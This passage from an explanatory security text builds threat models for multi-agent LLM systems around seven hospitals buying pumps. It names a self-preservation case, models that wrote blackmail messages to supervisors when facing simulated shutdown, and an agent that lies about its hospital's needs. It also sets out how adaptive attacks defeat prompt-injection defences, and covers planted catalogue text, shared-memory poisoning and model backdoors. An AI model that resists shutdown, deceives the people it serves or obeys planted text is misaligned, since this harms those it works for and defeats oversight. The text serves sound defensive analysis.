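Two of the defences emphasise the user's request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adapted ones succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% for known attacks to 96% for adapted ones. The hospital's ordering agent treats marked catalogue text as information only, but if the mark is just more text that the model is supposed to respect, a determined pump maker will probably get past it. An ordinary program that refuses any order above a fixed sum doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

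Tests of the MELON defence separate the effect of the attacker's knowledge from the effect of the attacker's effort. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a hidden dummy task, and raises an alarm if both runs call the same tools. It relies on the attacker not knowing the dummy task. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so secrecy reduced successful attacks but did not prevent most of them.

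The test conditions favoured the attacker, because the search had ample computing power and, against the filters, received each filter's confidence score. A pump maker who plants text in a catalogue would not normally see that score. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues accept that filters stop careless attackers, and warn against comparing the percentages across defences. A designer could reasonably assume a weaker attacker when estimating how many everyday incidents a filter will prevent, but a claim that a defence withstands attack needs testing against the stronger one. Even then, automated tests may understate the danger, because on a subset of the tests the search succeeded 69% of the time while the human contestants together succeeded every time. The honest agents that Ju and colleagues trained on recorded attacks still need a test of this kind.

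Sources also differ in what they mean by "adaptive". Duddu and colleagues observe that machine-learning papers use the word for an attacker that knows the defence. In older security research, authors assume the attacker has that knowledge and call it adaptive if it adjusts each attempt to earlier responses. A paper can therefore report an "adaptive" attack that used no feedback.

### How much the attacker can compute

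Cryptographers usually assume a bounded attacker, one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the key length. An unbounded attacker can try every key. Only some of the guarantees for the seven hospitals depend on the attacker being bounded.

| Guarantee | Needs a bound on computing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Masked sum, masks agreed over a private line | no | the messages fit every set of honest budgets with the same total equally well |
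| Masked sum, masks sent under public-key encryption | yes | an unbounded attacker could decrypt the masks and subtract them |
| Agreement without signatures, over direct lines, two liars | no | the proof relies on counting reports, not on secrets |
| Agreement with signatures, more than two liars | yes | an unbounded attacker could forge signatures |
| Median of posted numbers, three liars | no | the median stays within the honest range |

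Dolev and Yao's model doesn't fit into this table because it assumes that the attacker can't break the encryption. A proof in that model therefore needs a further argument that the actual encryption is strong enough, like the one Backes and colleagues gave for the repaired Needham-Schroeder protocol.

With modern encryption, it is safe to assume a bound on the attacker's computing power. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Defences built from LLMs have no comparable margin. If a cluster of graphics processors can defeat a defence in 24 hours, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues do not accept the computing needed as a reason to call it secure.

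A defender can limit an attacker's attempts more easily than its computing power. GCG, a well-known automated attack, uses 256,000 queries (512 in each of 500 steps) to find one short piece of text. A hospital's agent could stop answering an account long before it had sent that many. This limit works against a pump maker with one account, less well against one with a thousand fake accounts, and not at all against a fellow hospital, which can practise on its own copy of the model.

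Secrets that must last for decades are a reason to assume an unbounded attacker, because a network provider can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them if better methods appear. By then the pump budgets will be worthless, but patient records may still be sensitive.

### When the attacker chooses its members

A static attacker picks the members it will control before the run starts, while an adaptive attacker, in the cryptographic sense, picks them during the run, after seeing some of the messages.

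Suppose the seven hospitals draw three of themselves at random to check the suppliers' claims, and two votes out of three decide. A static attacker that already controls two hospitals controls the vote in 5 of the 35 possible draws, or about 14% of the time. An adaptive attacker that can take over any two hospitals waits for the draw and takes over two of the checkers, so it always controls the vote. The hospitals could remove this advantage by letting each checker learn privately that it has been drawn and stay anonymous until it has voted.

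The static assumption is easier to satisfy, and it's reasonable if breaking into a hospital takes weeks and the check takes an hour. It fits LLM agents less well. Lupinacci and colleagues showed that a single planted document can make an agent install software that gives an attacker control of the machine, so an attacker with access to the catalogue might corrupt a checker while it works.

### Attackers that move

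A mobile attacker gives up some members as it takes over others. It could control only one hospital at a time and still take over all seven in the course of a year, so a limit on f must include a time period, such as "at most two in any month".

Suppose hospitals A, B and C split a secret number, 50, into shares of 13, 22 and 15. An attacker that reads A's share in January, B's in February and C's in March can add them to get 50. To prevent this, the hospitals can refresh the shares each month by adding random numbers that sum to zero, like the masks on their budgets. Adding 5, −9 and 4 in February gives 18, 13 and 19, and adding −3, 10 and −7 in March gives 15, 23 and 12. The attacker now holds 13, 13 and 12, which sum to 38 and don't reveal the secret. The method works only if each hospital deletes its old shares, so an agent that keeps a full log of its work would defeat it.

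The attacker's influence can also outlast its control. If an attacker controls hospital D's agent for one day, it can write a note in the group's shared memory that a rival's pump is under recall. The agents will read that note in every later discussion, even though D's agent is honest again. Yang and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary messages because stored state can bring an influence back after the original exchange has ended. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest treating access to shared memory as a separate dimension of an attacker model.

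A limit on how many members an attacker controls at once doesn't account for what a member wrote while compromised, which remains after the member is recovered. The hospitals would need to know who wrote each entry and when, and which later summaries drew on it. They could then remove everything D wrote that day and whatever other agents derived from it.

### Attackers that delay messages

An attacker that controls the network can also choose when messages arrive. The guarantees for signed messages assume a known limit on delivery time, and without one, signed messages lose part of their advantage.

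Suppose three of the seven hospitals may be liars, everyone signs, and messages may take any length of time. A hospital can't wait for all seven, because three may stay silent on purpose, so it has to act after hearing from four. Two honest hospitals may hear from different sets of four that share only one member. If that member is a liar, it can send a signed "bid" to one hospital and a signed "wait" to the other, and the two may act differently before they can compare signatures. With two liars, each hospital waits for five. Any two sets of five share at least three members, and at least one of those is honest. The limit is therefore two, as it was without signatures.

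The hospitals can restore a time limit by treating late messages as missing. An honest hospital whose messages the attacker delays then counts as faulty, which uses up part of f.

### One mind or several

When an attacker model allows several compromised members, its author has to decide whether to keep the usual worst-case assumption that a single attacker controls them all.

*Attack Interference in Non-Collaborative Scenarios for Security Protocol Analysis* (Fiazza, Peroli and Viganò, 2011) reports that researchers have proved that cooperating attackers on a network can be modelled as a single attacker without losing anything. If two Dolev-Yao attackers share everything they know, one attacker with their combined knowledge can do whatever the pair could.

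The argument fails if the attackers share nothing, and such attackers can interfere with each other. Two rival pump makers might both intercept hospital A's message and each substitute its own figure. B then receives two conflicting messages that appear to come from A and becomes suspicious. Fiazza and colleagues modelled two equally powerful attackers acting on one flawed protocol and found that their attacks could interfere. They suggest exploiting this with a "network guardian", a friendly attacker that disrupts hostile ones. They present this as a proof of concept, and repairing the protocol is better where possible.

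A protocol that withstands one all-powerful attacker also withstands weaker ones that don't cooperate, so assuming a single attacker is safer. However, it can require more resources. If the author assumes that curious hospitals won't pool what they know, each hospital need only share masks with its two neighbours in a ring. Otherwise the hospitals need more masks.

For privacy, the assumption that members won't collude has to hold for as long as they keep their records. Two hospitals that distrust each other in March may merge in May and combine their logs. The assumption is more credible for integrity, because a false message can only affect the result if it arrives while the others are still deciding.

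The single mind isn't always the worst case either, because it leaves out the curious honest members that Alon and colleagues count separately.

### An attacker as seven sets

Between total cooperation and none lies the case in which one attacker passes on a particular result to another. Duddu and colleagues describe each attacker as a tuple (an ordered list) of seven sets:

TM = (Obj, Role, Cap, Opt, K_M, I, K_D)

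The last column of the table gives these settings for a curious hospital that wants to know whether a purchase it has heard about was in a neighbour's training records.

| Set | What it records | Possible values | Curious hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obj | objective | for example poisoning, copying the model, membership inference | membership inference |
| Role | place in the making and use of the model | the eight roles from data owner to client | data owner and model trainer |
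| Cap | whether it departs from its prescribed role | honest-but-curious, malicious | honest-but-curious |
| Opt | whether it adjusts its queries to earlier answers | adaptive, non-adaptive | adaptive |
| K_M | knowledge of the model | none, black-box, grey-box, white-box | white-box |
| I | number of queries | none, one, a fixed number, unlimited | unlimited, on its own copy |
| K_D | knowledge of the training data | none, or data with no, partial or full overlap | partial overlap, through its own records |

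The objective is the attacker's goal, the role is its position and the capability is its behaviour. The other four sets describe its power. For black-box and grey-box attackers, K_M also specifies how much of each answer the attacker sees, and K_D specifies whether it has correct answers to check its attack against.

Duddu and colleagues say that the notation allows an operation for combining two attackers, but they don't write one out. They give a guideline instead, which compares what the first attack produces with what the second one needs:

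1. List the factors that the first attack changes, such as how well the attacker can imitate the model.
2. List the factors that affect the success of the second attack.
3. If a factor appears in both lists and the first attack moves it in a direction that helps the second, expect collusion to pay. If the direction hurts, don't expect it. If the lists have nothing in common, draw no conclusion.
4. Ignore any factor that the second attacker already has without help.

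For example, suppose a pump maker wants to know what share of the hospitals' past purchases went to a rival. It can train imitation models on data with different shares and see which one behaves most like the real model. Its imitations will be better if a partner has first copied the real model by querying it. Duddu and colleagues tested this kind of paired attack on photographs of faces, where the attacker had to guess whether the share in question was 45% or 55% of the training data. On one dataset, imitations trained independently gave 55% accuracy, barely better than chance. Imitations copied from the target model gave at least 91.5%. On a second dataset, accuracy rose from 70% to at least 98%.

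The fourth step helps decide which coalitions matter. A hospital already has the weights, so it gains nothing from a partner that copies models. But a pump maker gains a great deal from a hospital that hands over the weights, because this takes it from black-box to white-box knowledge. The hospitals' threat model should therefore treat a hospital and a supplier working together as one attacker.

Duddu and colleagues also predicted that poisoning a model would make it harder to copy, so a poisoner and a copier would have no reason to cooperate. On one image dataset, a copy agreed with the original on 66.6% of test images when the original was not poisoned, and on 40.1% with the lightest poisoning. But the poisoned model's accuracy had fallen from 62% to 34%, so the test may show only that a badly damaged model is hard to copy. A backdoor that left ordinary behaviour intact might give a different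 result.

Duddu and colleagues call the guideline heuristic because it relies on correlations reported in earlier work. They extend it to chains of three or more attackers by checking one pair at a time, which would miss a combination that works only when all the attackers take part.

The tuple also describes an attack on one model, not on a group of agents, so it omits how many members the attacker controls, where they sit in the topology and when the attacker chooses them. An author would have to add all three to use it for the pump purchase. The cautious way to merge two attackers who cooperate fully is to pool their roles and objectives and take the stronger value in each of the other sets. A curious hospital and a pump maker would then form one attacker that has the weights, takes part in the discussion and writes the catalogue that the other six agents read.

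## Stating the attacker's goal as a condition that can be checked

An attacker model must state the attacker's goal, even if it already specifies that the attacker has the weights, takes part in the discussion and writes the catalogue. "It wants the budgets" is too vague to test, because success could mean learning a budget exactly, coming within 10% of it, or finding out only whether it is above a certain figure. Two testers who chose different definitions could study the same runs and disagree about whether the defence had failed. The attacker model therefore needs a winning condition, a statement that the records of a test either satisfy or don't.

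### Secrecy as a guessing game

Cryptographers state secrecy as a game. Suppose hospitals A and B again compute the lower of their two price limits, and a curious A, whose limit is €900, wants to learn B's. A tester could run the game like this:

1. The attacker names two limits that B might have, say €950 and €1,100.
2. The tester flips a coin in private and gives B's agent one of them.
3. The agents compute the result, and the attacker sees whatever its position lets it see.
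4. The attacker guesses which limit B had.

Both limits must lead to the same result, here €900. If they were €850 and €1,100, the result would reveal which limit was used, and the attacker would win even against a perfect protocol.

A blind guess is right half the time, so cryptographers measure how far the attacker gets beyond that. If p is the share of correct guesses,

advantage = 2p − 1

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker that is always right. Suppose B's agent lets its limit slip in 60% of runs and reveals nothing in the rest. The attacker is right in all of the leaky runs and in half of the others, so p = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and the advantage is 0.6, exactly the share of runs that leaked.

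*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game of the same kind. The tester trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training record or a fresh one, and the attacker guesses which it is. When Nasr and colleagues attacked federated training of one image network, a passive contributor guessed right 72.2% of the time and the most active aggregator 87.3%. Their advantages are 2 × 0.722 − 1 = 0.444 and 2 × 0.873 − 1 = 0.746. The aggregator's accuracy is only about a fifth higher than the contributor's, but its advantage is about two-thirds higher.

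One run can't settle the game, because a correct guess may be luck. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, explains that requirements about information flow depend on how several runs of a system compare, so a single run isn't enough to judge them. If B's agent writes its limit in a message, one transcript proves the leak. But a transcript without the figure doesn't rule out a leak, since the agent may argue harder for cheap pumps whenever its limit is low. Detecting that requires comparing runs with both limits.

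The number of runs also affects how precise the estimate is. If the attacker guesses right in 60 runs out of 100, the estimated advantage is 0.2, but the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4. Cryptographers require the advantage to be negligible. Nobody can prove that for agents that write free text, so the threat model has to state a maximum advantage and a number of runs, such as below 0.1 over 2,000 runs.

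### The few people an average hides

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, so its success rate is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5, or 50.05%. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have an advantage of 0.001, but attack B is useless in practice, while attack A exposes ten people in every 10,000.

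Real attacks differ in the same way. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack that labels a record a member if the model's loss on it is low. On an image model, the attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its predictions of membership were most confident, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it correctly labelled every image a non-member. Identifying non-members is usually a much smaller breach of privacy than identifying members.

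The average also doesn't show how many records an attacker wrongly flags when members are rare. Suppose a hospital holds 10,000 purchase records from the market, and 100 of them are in its neighbour's training data. An attack that correctly classifies 72.2% of members and 72.2% of non-members flags 72 members and about 2,750 other records, so under 3% of the records it flags are members. Another attack might find only five of the 100 members but wrongly flag just 0.1% of the other records, or about ten. A third of the records it flags are members, though its advantage is only 0.049.

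Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, meaning the share of members an attack finds when it wrongly flags at most, say, 0.1% of non-members. By this measure, the simple attack found no members. Their own attack trains many models with and without the record in question and checks which group the target model's loss resembles. At low false-positive rates, it found ten times as many members as earlier attacks. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a growing consensus against average accuracy, and *LeakBoost* (2026) treats the low false-positive measure as the convention.

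The 87.3% can't be converted to this measure. The test had only 100 non-members, so a single false alarm gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### Decisions the honest members couldn't have reached

Integrity is easier to check, because one run can show that the attacker won. The condition has to separate decisions the honest members could have reached from those they couldn't. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *On the Validity of Consensus*, express it as a function, val, that takes the honest members' proposals, c, and returns the set of acceptable decisions. The attacker wins if the group decides on a value v and

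v ∉ val(c)

In the earlier example, five honest agents propose €900, €920, €950, €980 and €1,000, and two liars each propose €2,000. Discarding extremes gives a ceiling of €977, while plain averaging gives €1,250. The table checks this example against five conditions that Civit and colleagues describe.

| Condition | Acceptable decisions here | €977 | €1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak validity: if everyone is honest and proposes the same number, the group chooses it | any | acceptable | acceptable |
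| Strong validity: if all honest members propose the same number, the group chooses it | any | acceptable | acceptable |
| Convex-hull validity: the decision lies in the range of the honest proposals | €900 to €1,000 | acceptable | attacker wins |
| Median validity: the decision is close to the honest median, here within €30 | €920 to €980 | acceptable | attacker wins |
| Correct-proposal validity: an honest member proposed the decision | the five honest numbers | attacker wins | attacker wins |

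Strong validity is one of the most studied conditions, but it doesn't restrain the liars here because the honest hospitals disagree. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) points out that no method can generally guarantee correct-proposal validity when there are many possible values. If all seven hospitals propose different numbers and the liars otherwise behave honestly, any number the group picks might be a liar's.

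The range condition suits prices but not choices between products. If the hospitals number three pump models 1, 2 and 3, and some honest members want model 1 while the rest want model 3, model 2 lies in their range although none of them wants it. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (2024) makes the same objection for votes between candidates.

The attacker's power limits which conditions are worth writing down. Civit and colleagues prove that if n ≤ 3f and messages may be late for an unknown period, a group can guarantee a condition only if some fixed decision always satisfies it. Seven hospitals with three liars therefore can't guarantee a ceiling within the honest range. They could guarantee "a ceiling within the honest range or no purchase", but never buying anything would also meet that condition.

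All five conditions are untargeted, meaning that the attacker wins with any unacceptable decision. A targeted attacker wants a particular result, such as an order for its own pump. Its success has to be measured against how often the honest group would choose that result anyway. If the honest group would choose that pump in 40% of runs, an attacker that gets it chosen in 60% has added only 20 percentage points. A targeted attacker may also get what it wants without making the decision unacceptable. The liars who moved the ceiling from €950 to €977 kept it within the honest range, but a pump maker that charges the ceiling would earn an extra €5,400 on 200 pumps.

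Checking any of these conditions requires a record of what the honest members proposed. The hospitals would have one if each agent wrote down its number before the discussion. Even with that record, a legitimate change of mind would sometimes violate the range condition and be mistaken for an attack. If a hospital truthfully reports that the cheapest pumps are under recall, the whole group may reasonably settle on €1,050. A decision outside the original range is therefore only a reason to examine the discussion, unless the hospitals have agreed that no discussion may move the ceiling that far.

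### How the condition changes an experiment's result

Two experiments with LLM agents define a "valid" outcome differently. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents start from random numbers between 0 and 50 and try to agree within 50 rounds. They called an outcome valid if all honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game for a fixed number of rounds and called an outcome valid if the honest agents held the same number at the end. If the attackers got every honest agent to settle on 47, and none of them had started with it, the outcome would be valid under Anand and Pappas's definition but not under that of Berdoz and colleagues.

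Anand and Pappas found that fifteen honest agents running on a small Llama model nearly always agreed once a program removed the extreme proposals before the agents read them. Without that filter, they often failed to agree even when the number of attackers was within the classical limit. The result concerns only agreement, because their definition doesn't depend on which number the agents chose. Their attackers proposed numbers near the ends of the scale, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker proposing moderate numbers could evade the filter.

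Berdoz and colleagues added one to four attackers to eight honest agents. They conclude that attackers mainly prevent agreement rather than corrupt it, because most failures came from running out of time and the group rarely stopped on an invalid result. But they had instructed the attackers to prevent agreement, so this is weak evidence about attackers in general. An attacker with the targeted goal of a high number might have corrupted more decisions.

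In 600 runs without any attacker, Berdoz and colleagues saw valid agreement in only 41.6%. A tester who credited the attacker with every failed run would report a high success rate for an attacker that did nothing. A fairer measure resembles the advantage in the guessing game:

gain = (failure rate with the attacker) − (failure rate with an honest member in its place)

In the positions game of Ju and colleagues, the group failed 86.0% of the time with the trained insider and 54.2% without it, so the insider's gain was 31.8 percentage points.

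### No decision by the deadline

Proofs about distributed systems usually require that every honest member eventually decides. No test can show that a system fails this requirement, because an undecided group might still decide later. Adding a deadline makes availability checkable. For example, the attacker wins if any honest hospital has no ceiling by noon on the day the tender closes.

The deadline must allow for the attacker's control over timing. Civit and colleagues recall that if messages can take any length of time, no deterministic program can guarantee a decision when even one member may crash. Designers therefore often promise a decision only within some time after messages start arriving promptly. A network provider that blocks every message until the tender closes doesn't break that promise, but it leaves the hospitals without pumps. The threat model should specify whether this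 counts as a win for the attacker.

A fallback decision removes one way for the attacker to win but may create another. Suppose the hospitals use last year's ceiling of €1,050 if they haven't agreed in time. They then always have a ceiling, but a pump maker that likes €1,050 can get it by stalling. Defences can also reduce availability. When Berdoz and colleagues warned honest agents that attackers might be present, the rate of valid agreement with the larger of their two models fell from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were no attackers.

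### Goals that exist only between agents

Confidentiality, integrity and availability apply to a single agent as well as to a group. Yang and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into seven risk families, some of which apply only to groups. The right-hand column states each family as a winning condition for the pump purchase.

| Risk family | The attacker wins if |
|---|---|
| Containment failure | text planted with one hospital's agent changes what another hospital's agent does |
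| Loss of independence | two hospitals' safety checks share errors that separate checks would not |
| Collective-decision integrity failure | the ceiling lies outside the honest range |
| Trajectory and goal integrity failure | the agents negotiate a five-year service contract that no hospital authorised |
| Cross-principal confidentiality breach | a member's advantage in guessing another's limit exceeds the stated figure |
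| Transitive authorization failure | the ordering agent places an order on a permission that covered only collecting quotes |
| Availability and resource-isolation failure | one member's messages use up the coordinator's capacity and the others miss the deadline |

Loss of independence needs a statistical check. Suppose two agents each miss 10% of dangerous pumps. If their errors were independent, they would both miss 1% of them. If they both miss 8%, the second opinion adds little. Dishonest agents could produce this overlap through hidden messages, but it could also come from the model they share.

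To check authorization, the hospitals need a log that links each action to the permission behind it. Suppose a hospital allows its agent to collect quotes, and the agent passes the task on. If a summary then drops the word "quotes", the ordering agent sees an approved request for 40 pumps. Only someone who follows the permission from start to finish can see that nobody approved the purchase.

Yang and colleagues count lower accuracy, less agreement or a drift in behaviour as a security failure only if it breaks a stated property. If a group of agents chooses worse delivery dates after an eighth hospital joins, that is a performance problem unless its threat model lists delivery dates as something to protect. Likewise, in an experiment, a trained insider that lowers a group's accuracy on exam questions causes a security failure if the system was meant to protect the group's answer, as it plausibly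 is in a debate held to find that answer.

The rule stops researchers from presenting every disappointing result as an attack, but it depends on the author's list of properties. An attacker that causes harm the author didn't think of hasn't won under the stated conditions. So after an unexpected loss, the hospitals should ask whether to add a condition instead of concluding that the system was secure.

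Yang and colleagues also found much more evidence on the families of spread and manipulated decisions than on those of redirected goals and exhausted resources. They describe how one attack could pass through several families, for instance by spreading, then swaying a decision, then gaining authority to act, but note that no single study has demonstrated the whole chain.

### Whose goal it is

A winning condition doesn't depend on why the attacker wants the result. The motive still matters for defence, because some measures work only on attackers who can be deterred.

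*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) studies groups whose members store backup copies of each other's files. Every member would gain by storing less for the others. The paper divides members into three classes. Altruistic members follow the rules even when breaking them would pay. Rational members break the rules if and only if this increases their net benefit, which the designer knows how to calculate. The third class is the usual Byzantine one, which includes members pursuing a benefit the designer doesn't know about.

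Aiyer and colleagues object that the classical model counts every departure from the rules as a fault. If all seven hospitals would gain by exaggerating, f could be 7, and no Byzantine method works. A model with only selfish members has a different weakness, because one broken or malicious member may disrupt a system designed for it. They therefore allow at most (n − 2)/3 Byzantine members and assume that all the others are rational. Seven hospitals can then tolerate one Byzantine member, or two if the other five are sure to follow the rules.

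The defence against rational members is to ensure that they gain nothing by lying. Suppose the seven hospitals want ceilings of €900, €920, €940, €950, €980, €1,000 and €1,020. If the group uses the average, the first hospital can report €500 instead of €900 and lower the ceiling from €959 to €901, almost exactly what it wants. If the group uses the median, the same lie leaves the ceiling at €950, and a report above €950 would only raise it. Under the median, a hospital that wants the ceiling as close as possible to its own figure has no reason to lie.

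The other incentives come from accountability. In Aiyer and colleagues' system, a member that signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data has signed proof of its misconduct. Silence is harder to punish, because the others can't prove who failed to send a message. Members therefore refuse service to anyone who doesn't answer, and impose extra work on anyone who answers late. These penalties only work if identities are known and membership is restricted. Aiyer and colleagues also assume that rational members don't collude, and count those that do as Byzantine, so two hospitals that bargain as a pair would exceed the limit of one Byzantine member.

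Some attackers are rational but profit from failure. *Building Regular Registers with Rational Malicious Servers and Anonymous Clients* (2017) studies servers that gain by preventing a protocol from working correctly, not by saving effort. An example is a hospital employee who takes a bribe from a pump maker to stall the purchase. A better deal for the hospital wouldn't deter the employee, but a penalty larger than the bribe might.

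An agent may also have a harmful aim that no person gave it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models facing a simulated shutdown wrote blackmail messages to their supervisors. A less dramatic case is an agent that accepts high prices too readily because its training rewarded it for closing deals. Under the definitions of Aiyer and colleagues, this agent is Byzantine because nobody knows what benefit it pursues. Incentives aimed at its hospital don't change the agent's next message, though they may persuade the hospital to replace the agent.

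| Source of the goal | Example in the pump purchase | Measures that address it | Measure that probably won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | a pump maker takes over hospital D's agent | access controls, withdrawing credentials, restoring the agent | penalties for hospital D's dishonesty |
| A self-interested member | hospital D tells its agent to exaggerate | the median rule, signed records, penalties | restoring the agent, since D would give it the same instructions |
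| The agent's training | the agent favours quick deals at high prices | changing the training rewards, monitoring, limits on spending | stricter logins |

Some cases do not fit a single row. For example, a manager may tell an agent to get the best deal, and the agent may decide to lie about the hospital's needs. Access controls would not catch this, because the manager was allowed to give that instruction. Limits on what the agent can do without approval are more useful in such cases.

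### One worst case or several attackers

The usual worst-case assumption of a single Byzantine attacker leaves out the attacker's motives. The best argument for leaving them out is that a proof then covers every goal, including ones its author never imagined. Another reason is that motives can change during a purchase. Aiyer and colleagues themselves insist that testing a protocol against a list of known attacks isn't enough, and that designers must prove it safe against any strategy the attacker model allows.

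The argument depends on having a proof, because an experiment tests an attacker with one particular goal. Calling that attacker Byzantine doesn't make the result general. For example, the attackers in Berdoz and colleagues' game were instructed to stall, so the results apply to that goal. Most evidence about groups of LLM agents comes from experiments, so testers would have to try several goals and report the result for each.

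Assuming the worst case can also make the problem impossible to solve. If every hospital would cheat whenever it would benefit, treating them all as Byzantine leaves no honest members for a guarantee to protect. Assuming instead that the hospitals respond to incentives makes a solution possible, but this assumption fails if the author has misjudged what they want. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) notes that even Byzantine behaviour could come from maximising some benefit, so "rational" describes only members who maximise a benefit that the model includes.

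For the pump purchase, the approach of Aiyer and colleagues seems the better starting point. The threat model can allow one Byzantine hospital and assume the other six will cheat only if they gain from it. A harmful aim in the shared model needs a separate entry because it could affect all seven agents at once, which neither assumption covers.

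## Checking a finished threat model

A winning condition completes an attacker's entry in the threat model, so the hospitals can now list all their attackers in one table. The hospitals want to protect their budgets, the price ceiling, the orders their agents place and the purchasing records used to train the shared model.

Suppose they have settled on this design. An ordinary program at each hospital holds the budget and sends it masked, and every pair of hospitals exchanges its masks under encryption. Each agent proposes a ceiling before the discussion starts. The programs sign the seven proposals, check that everyone has the same list and take the median. The agents then discuss the purchase, and the first median stands unless the hospitals' staff approve a different one afterwards.

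| Attacker | Position | Behaviour | Power | Goal | Guarantee claimed | Trusted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network provider | observer | passive | copies all traffic | read a budget | sees no message text | encryption | proof |
| Network provider | observer | passive | sees sizes, times and addresses | learn that a purchase is under way | none | – | out of scope |
| Network provider or coordinator company | other outsider or operator | active | blocks every message | leave the group without a ceiling | none | – | out of scope |
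| Coordinator company, or pump maker with a registered key | operator or other outsider | active | alters and replays messages, starts conversations | pass as a hospital | members reject forged and replayed messages | signatures, key directory | proof |
| Purchasing clerk | other outsider | active | one account | extract an agent's instructions | none | – | out of scope |
| Pump maker and one hospital together | other outsider and participant | active | write the catalogue, have the model's weights, know the defences | trigger an unapproved order | under 1% of attempts succeed | the testers' skill | tests |
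| Up to five curious hospitals | participant | passive | pool their records | learn another hospital's budget | learn only the total of the other budgets | encrypted masks between every pair | proof |
| One dishonest hospital | participant | active | enters any budget | falsify the group's total | none | – | out of scope |
| One dishonest hospital | participant | active, Byzantine | sends anything to anyone | push the first median outside the others' range | the median stays in that range | signatures, fixed membership, the shared model, six hospitals that lie only if they gain | proof |
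| One dishonest hospital | participant | active | has practised on old transcripts | move the median during the discussion | shifts it by over €30 at most 5 percentage points more often than an honest member would | test agents that resemble the real ones | tests |
| Coordinator company | operator | passive | reads the whole discussion | tell which of two budgets a hospital has | advantage below 0.1 over 2,000 runs | no budget in any agent's instructions | tests |
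| Aggregation server | operator | passive | sees the sum of the masked updates | tell whether a record was in the training data | finds at most 1% of members at 0.1% false alarms | the masks, and hospitals that compare the models they receive | tests |
| Any training contributor | training contributor | active | plants records or sends false updates | put a backdoor in the shared model | none | – | out of scope |

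The limits in the test rows are examples, and the hospitals would set their own based on how much harm a leak or a bad ceiling would do them. A proof covers only the method as written, under the assumptions in the "Trusted" column. If a programming error made the hospitals reuse last year's masks, the proof would still be valid, but anyone who had kept last year's masked numbers could work out how much each budget had changed.

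Some rows also affect each other. The hospitals have declared backdoors in the shared model out of scope, but a backdoor could make them overpay without breaking the median's guarantee. Suppose a phrase in a catalogue makes all seven agents propose €1,400. The median is then €1,400, which lies within the range of the proposals, so the attacker hasn't won under the stated condition, although every hospital overpays. Anyone who cites the median guarantee therefore also has to state the assumption that the shared model is trusted.

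The signed list creates a conflict between secrecy and integrity because it lets everyone check the median but also shows each hospital's proposed price to the other six. The masked sum hides total budgets but not these prices. The hospitals can record this exposure as a limit of the design or do the extra work of calculating the median inside a secure protocol.

Every exclusion in a threat model needs a stated reason and consequence. A worked example in the playbook for MAESTRO, a threat-modelling framework, lists each assumption with its effect. One entry assumes that an outside company hosts the model and nobody else can reach the weights, and notes that this lowers the risk of poisoning. That assumption would be false for the hospitals, which receive the weights in every round of training. Because the entry names the threat, a reader who notices the difference knows to add poisoning back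 to the threat model.

### Guarantees that cover only outsiders

Claims about encryption and logins that hold for outsiders are easily repeated for members, for whom they may be false. The Needham-Schroeder protocol, for example, kept strangers out, but Lowe found that it failed against a registered user. More recently, the filter in *AgentLeak* nearly eliminated leaks in final answers but not in internal channels, so it doesn't prove that the seven agents keep secrets from each other.

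*Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens when agents belong to different organisations. Many defences assume that somebody can log every message in one place, or that a single overseer can replay the traffic. Several popular frameworks also simulate the staff of one company under a central coordinator. Legal and privacy rules may forbid separate hospitals to share their logs, so a defence that works among one company's agents may lack the logs it needs. This is a position paper, and it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

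A reader can spot the fault by looking for claims that name a barrier ("encrypted", "authenticated", "behind the firewall") but not who is inside it. If no attacker in the threat model holds a valid key, the guarantee covers only outsiders.

### Tests with a weaker attacker than the claim names

Most of the published defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested had looked strong but failed against attacks designed for them. A threat model can also use a term that is broader than the attacker it tests. *TAMAS* calls some agents Byzantine, a term that normally covers arbitrary behaviour, but these agents only send inconsistent or useless output.

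Random faults are another weak substitute for an attacker. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends "chaos engineering", in which testers deliberately delay or corrupt messages to see whether the system still works. This helps find fragile parts of the system but shows little about how it would withstand a deliberate attack. Suppose a discussion has 200 messages and the system fails only if someone corrupts one particular message. A tester who corrupts one message at random in each of 100 runs has a 61% chance of never hitting it, while an attacker who knows which message matters succeeds in the first run.

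Success rates can hide the same problem. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent LLM systems. Thirteen of them calculate an attack success rate, but they use different units and definitions of success. If planted text takes over exactly one of seven agents in every run, the success rate is 14% per agent and 100% per run. The hospitals should distrust a rate reported without its unit, and a broad claim such as "resists prompt injection" if the tests used a fixed list of attacks.

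### Members who join, and members who talk

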